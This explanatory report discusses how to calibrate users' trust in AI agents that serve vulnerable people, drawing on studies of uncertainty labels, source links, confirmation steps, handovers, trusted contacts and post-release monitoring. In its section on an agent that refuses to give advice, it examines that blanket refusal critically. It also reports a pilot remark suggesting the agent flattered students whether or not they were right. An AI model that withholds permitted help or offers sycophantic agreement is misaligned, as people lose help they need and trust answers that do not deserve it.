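Improving the agent comes first where possible, because it requires nothing from the user. A clinic that buys an agent can't retrain the model, but it can often change the standing instructions. Changing users' beliefs takes less work, since a warning takes a minute to write, but it only helps people who can act on the warning. Narrowing what the agent does can send users elsewhere. If a clinic's agent refuses every question about medicines, some patients will ask a general chatbot that has no information about them.

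Developers need to diagnose under-trust the same way. They should encourage the depressed student to return to the self-help chatbot she abandoned only if tests show that it serves people like her well. If it does, they can fix the clumsy reply, tell her which tasks the chatbot handles well and let her start with an easy one.

### Expressions of uncertainty

Expressing uncertainty in an agent's answers gives users a reason to check them. In a 2024 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

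Models do not reliably express uncertainty where it is needed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not the answers are correct. Users then take an answer with no expression of uncertainty as a sign that the model is certain.

A much larger experiment suggests that developers achieve little by adding a separate confidence label. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the right one. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw sources, a confidence label or a percentage.

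On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence about 0.15 points more accurate than those marked as low confidence. They also rated correct answers about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, so the label affected their ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers put both labels on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows that an unreliable label can mislead people but doesn't measure how much a reliable one would help.

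Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about what confidence means. Participants described it as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, or the share that comes from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. An "85% confident" label could therefore make her less careful than no label at all.

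Warren and colleagues suggest that labels should err on the side of low confidence, because people resent a confident mistake more than a hesitant correct answer. This approach suits someone who can easily ask a pharmacist, but it could harm a woman alone with chest pain if the agent correctly tells her to call an ambulance and then adds that it is not very sure.

Studies of marking the doubtful words within an answer have produced conflicting results. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which word-level marks reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their choices about when to rely on the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), such marks made people agree with the AI more and did not help them find its errors. Marking doubtful relationships between facts made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied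 on the marks instead.

For a vulnerable user, a better expression of doubt would name the missing fact and the next step. Users don't need to know about probability to understand a message such as "I don't know what other tablets you take, so ask the pharmacist before you take this." Developers should still test whether the intended users do what the message recommends.

### Source links and personas

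Links to sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if people open them. In a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, summarised in *PaperTrail*, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues report that people who checked the sources judged better when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much.

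Most people do not open the source links an agent provides. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a three-part health conversation in which one reply contained a false statement and the links led to accurate information. Thirty-eight of them clicked on no links. One participant who had not checked the links was satisfied because the agent had "pasted source links". Links can therefore raise trust in a wrong answer even when they lead to the correction.

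The researchers tried to encourage participants to check sources by changing the agent's persona. Half used a friendly agent that used humour, and half used a scientific one that quoted statistics. Participants consulted the source pages more often with the friendly agent, but a few keen readers could have produced the difference. The typical participant never consulted a source page, and four people did so more than 20 times each, accounting for at least two fifths of all visits.

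People with low health literacy opened fewer links than those with high health literacy when the agent had a friendly persona, but more when it had a scientific one. If this holds in a larger study, one persona will not suit everyone. But the persona did not significantly affect whether participants answered the health questions correctly or relied on the false statement, so developers have no reason yet to choose a persona for safety.

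A more promising approach is to make the agent's answers easier to check. For a question about a medicine, the agent could show the relevant sentence from the leaflet beside its answer, in large type and the user's language. A user who cannot read the sentence could show it to a pharmacist.

### Making the user think first

Some designs make people form their own view before they see the agent's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had people either decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. People disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

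A person in a panic has little capacity for extra thought, and someone like user B, who was usually wrong when answering alone, would gain little from answering first. A required check like the one Liao and Sundar tested avoids this problem because it gives the user evidence, though the user must still be able to read it.

Factual questions, such as "Have you taken any other tablets today?", suit these users better than "What do you think you should do?" because they require less judgement.

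### Asking permission before acting

Agents increasingly book, buy and send things, so a mistake can take effect before the user has read about it. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a German chatbot for business travel requests, using data from 462 people. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details, and the other asked for confirmation first. Asking for confirmation had no significant effect on trust, sense of autonomy, transparency, ease of use or usefulness in separate analyses, although the five measures taken together differed slightly between the versions.

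Users may therefore accept a confirmation step without much annoyance. But the experiment did not measure how many wrong requests the step prevented, and preventing them is the main reason to have one. The participants were also employees doing a familiar task, whereas someone with dementia might approve the same grocery order three times.

Asking for permission is most useful before actions that cost money or are hard to undo. The question should state the consequence, as in "This will cancel your hospital appointment on Tuesday. Shall I cancel it?" If a user tends to agree with everything, a delay during which a relative can reverse the action protects them better than a second question.

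### Less human presentation, and lowering trust on purpose

Sympathy and small talk can make an agent seem more capable than it is, so removing them is one way to reduce excessive trust. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, cite an experiment in which a human-sounding name made people more willing to trust an agent and share banking details with it. They suggest letting users choose an openly synthetic voice. Removing a doctor's title or a human photograph does not make an agent less accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be cold answered about as well as the originals. But a lonely or ashamed user may stop talking to a cold agent, so a developer should remove false signs of expertise before removing ordinary courtesy.

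Dubiel and colleagues propose that an agent should sometimes lower the user's trust. In one sample exchange, a man asks for a cheap flight to Helsinki, and the agent displays the options on his smartwatch and highlights two. When he asks whether there are cheaper ones, the agent hesitates, with an "em" and a drawn-out syllable, then says that there may be, because it can't access every provider. It suggests that he contact the others.

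This lowers his trust only in the completeness of the search and gives him something to do about it. He can still trust the prices he was shown. An agent for patients could tell them that it cannot see their prescriptions but their pharmacist can. The hesitation is a weaker idea because it makes a machine sound more human, and a user who is hard of hearing may miss it.

In another exchange, a man orders his usual burger and the agent replies that "it is the fourth time this week that you are ordering fast food". It asks why, and when he says he has no time to cook, it suggests healthier restaurants that deliver. Dubiel and colleagues concede that users may find this confrontational. The exchange also concerns the man's diet more than his trust in the agent, and an adult with an intellectual disability probably already hears too many such remarks from people. The proposals are illustrations,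 and the researchers did not test them with users.

### An agent that refuses to give advice

A stricter approach is to remove the advice altogether. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes CASELy, an agent for students that asks one reflective question at a time, using only what the student has written. It is meant to refuse advice, recommendations and interpretations, so that the student still makes the decisions.

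In the pilot, four software engineering students each spent about 15 minutes with the system. Three had the Socratic dialogue, and one completed the same exercises without it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the three rated the experience 1.50 on average, and the fourth rated it 0. With one person in the control group, the difference may only reflect that person's taste.

The interviews suggest how such a design might work. One student appreciated being told that the decision was theirs, and another thought that people find it embarrassing to talk to someone face to face. Hassan and colleagues conclude that these remarks directly validate their theory of trust calibration, but the remarks can't support that conclusion. Interviews can reveal a reason that nobody had thought of, but they can't show that the students relied on the agent appropriately. That would require giving the students good and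 bad output and recording what they did with it, which the study didn't do.

Some of the remarks also suggest the opposite. One student reported that the agent "tells you that you think correctly" whether you do or not. This sounds like sycophancy, although the paper presents it as evidence that the agent does not flatter. Another student described "talking with someone real", even though the design was supposed to limit the agent's authority. The system also scores students' social skills and suggests exercises, so it still gives some advice.

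An agent that refuses to give advice could suit a student thinking over a quarrel, where no expert has the answer. Refusing would be dangerous for a person describing signs of a stroke, and cruel to someone looking for a food bank. The agent needs a short list of situations in which it stops asking questions and gives an instruction.

### Users who cannot check

Most of these remedies leave the final check to the user. London, Razin and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, explain why this can fail for people with mild cognitive impairment. They imagine Ann, a woman in her seventies whose doctor has long urged her to see a dietitian. When the doctor suggests it again, Ann replies, "What do I have to lose?" Both of them understand that she has agreed, but an assistant that summarises the conversation may miss her agreement.

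The assistant could ask Ann to confirm every item in its summary, but she would need the memory and attention that it was supposed to spare her. If the assistant keeps a recording, she will search it only if she knows that something is missing from the summary. If it warns her in advance that it misses implied promises, she has to watch for them herself during a conversation that is already hard to follow. London and colleagues argue that an assistant helps only if using it takes less effort than doing without it.

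Suppose the assistant saves Ann two minutes on each of 20 daily tasks, and each request for confirmation takes her a minute and a half. If it asks every time, she saves 10 minutes a day instead of 40. If it asks only about the three tasks where a mistake would matter most, she still saves more than 35. This works only if the developer can identify those tasks beforehand, and even then Ann may confirm a mistake. For medical appointments, the surgery could send the assistant a written list of what she agreed to, so that she does not have to check the details herself.

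Blanket warnings do not always work, and when they do, they may drive away people who have nobody else to help them. *PaperTrail* reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective, while Degachi and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers did not change trust. A migrant who cannot read her landlord's letter is worse off if "AI can make mistakes" persuades her to throw the letter away. The warning should apply only to the risky part and offer an alternative she can reach, such as a free advice line in her language.

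### Involving carers and clinicians

When neither the agent nor the user can catch a serious mistake, the service has to hand the conversation over to a person who can. Telling the user to contact a professional is not a handover if the user then has to find one. A handover works only if somebody answers, so before launch the service should decide which situations trigger one, who responds at night, how long the user will wait, and what the agent does if nobody answers.

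The person who takes over needs to know what happened, but an AI summary can mislead them. In *CareMirror* (2026), people who care for relatives with dementia worried that AI summaries of their own wellbeing would shape how clinicians saw them. They wanted AI to support their contact with clinicians without speaking for them. A service can address much of this concern by showing users the summary before sending it, letting them correct it, and attaching their own words.

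Carers also need a say in when the agent interrupts. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), a study about robots that would notice when a person with dementia is confused, six caregivers clearly preferred prompt, direct notification when someone needed to step in. But caregivers also described choosing not to correct a confused person, to avoid upsetting them. An agent that corrects every mistaken date, or reports it to a daughter at work, could make life worse for both the person and the daughter.

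Protecting people takes away some of their control over their own lives. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI for health questions, memory training or company. Oversight by other people and limits on what the system could do helped those with severe impairment but restricted those with mild impairment. Conflict over the restrictions became less visible as impairment worsened.

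All 11 participants with severe impairment took part through a doctor or relative, so nobody heard their own objections, and less visible conflict does not mean that they agreed. Meng and colleagues also cite the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. A man with mild dementia might prefer to ask an agent about his tablets in private and accept some chance of a bad answer, as other adults do.

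He and his carer can settle this while he is still able to. They could agree that the carer sees medicine questions but not conversations about his marriage, and set a date to review the arrangement. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) recommends consent from both people, partly because the younger carers in its interviews worried more about privacy than older people did. The carer's consent should never replace his while he can still decide.

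### Trusted contacts and age checks

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature for suicidal crises that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in with the user. The message doesn't include any of the user's chats.

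The design protects privacy well, since the user chooses the contact, can remove them and learns beforehand that the contact may be alerted. Its weakness is that people have to set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user was not prompted to set it up, and that the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

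An alert requires both a named contact and detection, so the rates multiply. If 5% of users in danger have named a contact and the system detects 60% of them, it can alert somebody for 3% of users in danger. Reviewing enough cases is also difficult. If 5% of the estimated 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week had a contact, and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 250 full-time reviewers, or fewer if many cases fell below its threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in users' messages.

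Experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, had heard people with suicidal thoughts ask to be able to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may keep them from naming anyone. A clinician could help a patient set up the contact during an appointment, when there is time to discuss whom to choose.

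OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's. Alerting the parent will often be right, but a teenager whose distress comes from home may stop confiding in the agent or open another account. The service should explain before the first conversation what a parent can learn, and offer a way to reach a counsellor outside the family.

Protections for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. A service can ask for a birth date, which is easy to falsify, estimate age from behaviour, or require an identity document or a face scan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and an automated estimate correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults. A third of the 135 people flagged will be adults. Adults with little schooling or an intellectual disability may write more like children, so they could be flagged and asked for a passport more often than other adults.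 Services can reduce this harm by making the safer settings good enough for any adult to use, and by deleting identity documents right after the check.

### Upkeep after release

A correction that worked in testing can stop working, and the service needs records to notice. The database behind the travel chatbot that Hennekeuser and colleagues tested kept conversations and a log of each action, so that somebody could audit them. A service for vulnerable users should record at least:

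- the date, the model version and the standing instructions in force
- the warnings and sources the agent displayed, and whether the user opened them
- each action, and who gave permission for it
- each handover, how long the user waited and what happened next
- conversations that ended straight after a warning or refusal, which may indicate people whom the remedy drove away

Most of these can be counts and times. The service can delete the full text after a few weeks unless it needs a conversation for an investigation, and it should tell users how long it keeps everything.

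Updates call for different tests, depending on what has changed.

| Change | What to test before vulnerable users receive it |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | All the test conversations, then supervised sessions with a few users |
| Personality, voice or standing instructions | All the test conversations, including those in which an upset user is wrong |
| Memory or sources | Questions that depend on earlier facts or on the new material |
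| Power to act | Harmless trial actions, including repeated and cancelled requests |
| Users or language | New profiles and a new test with those users |

After an update, staff should read every test conversation that used to pass and now fails, and rerun it several times because the agent may answer differently each time. Comparing total failures is not enough, since a rise from 12 to 18 failures in 300 conversations could easily be chance. Asking the agent the same few questions every week can also reveal an update that the vendor did not announce.

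Users also change, and an agent that has stayed the same can become unsafe within a year for someone with dementia. London and colleagues recommend periodic checks of whether an assistant still supports the activities its user values. For someone with dementia, the check should also cover whether they still notice mistakes and understand requests for permission.

The service should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a reason to excuse a failure. If a function is confirmed to have encouraged suicide or recommended a dangerous dose even once, staff should suspend it for everyone until they understand the cause. They should also suspend a function if its users depend on a handover line in emergencies and nobody is answering that line.

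Less serious failures need a threshold for pausing the service. Suppose staff review 100 random conversations a week, and the agent normally fails in 4% of them. If they pause the service whenever they find nine or more failures, chance alone will cause about one pause a year. If the failure rate tripled to 12%, they would have an 86% chance of reaching the threshold in a given week. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but interrupt a working service more often, which matters to people who depend on it every day.

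Somebody whose pay does not depend on the product's success should have the authority to stop it. Often it is enough to switch off one function, such as advice on medicines, while the agent continues to explain letters. If the whole service has to close at short notice, users need a plain message and a phone number that a person answers.
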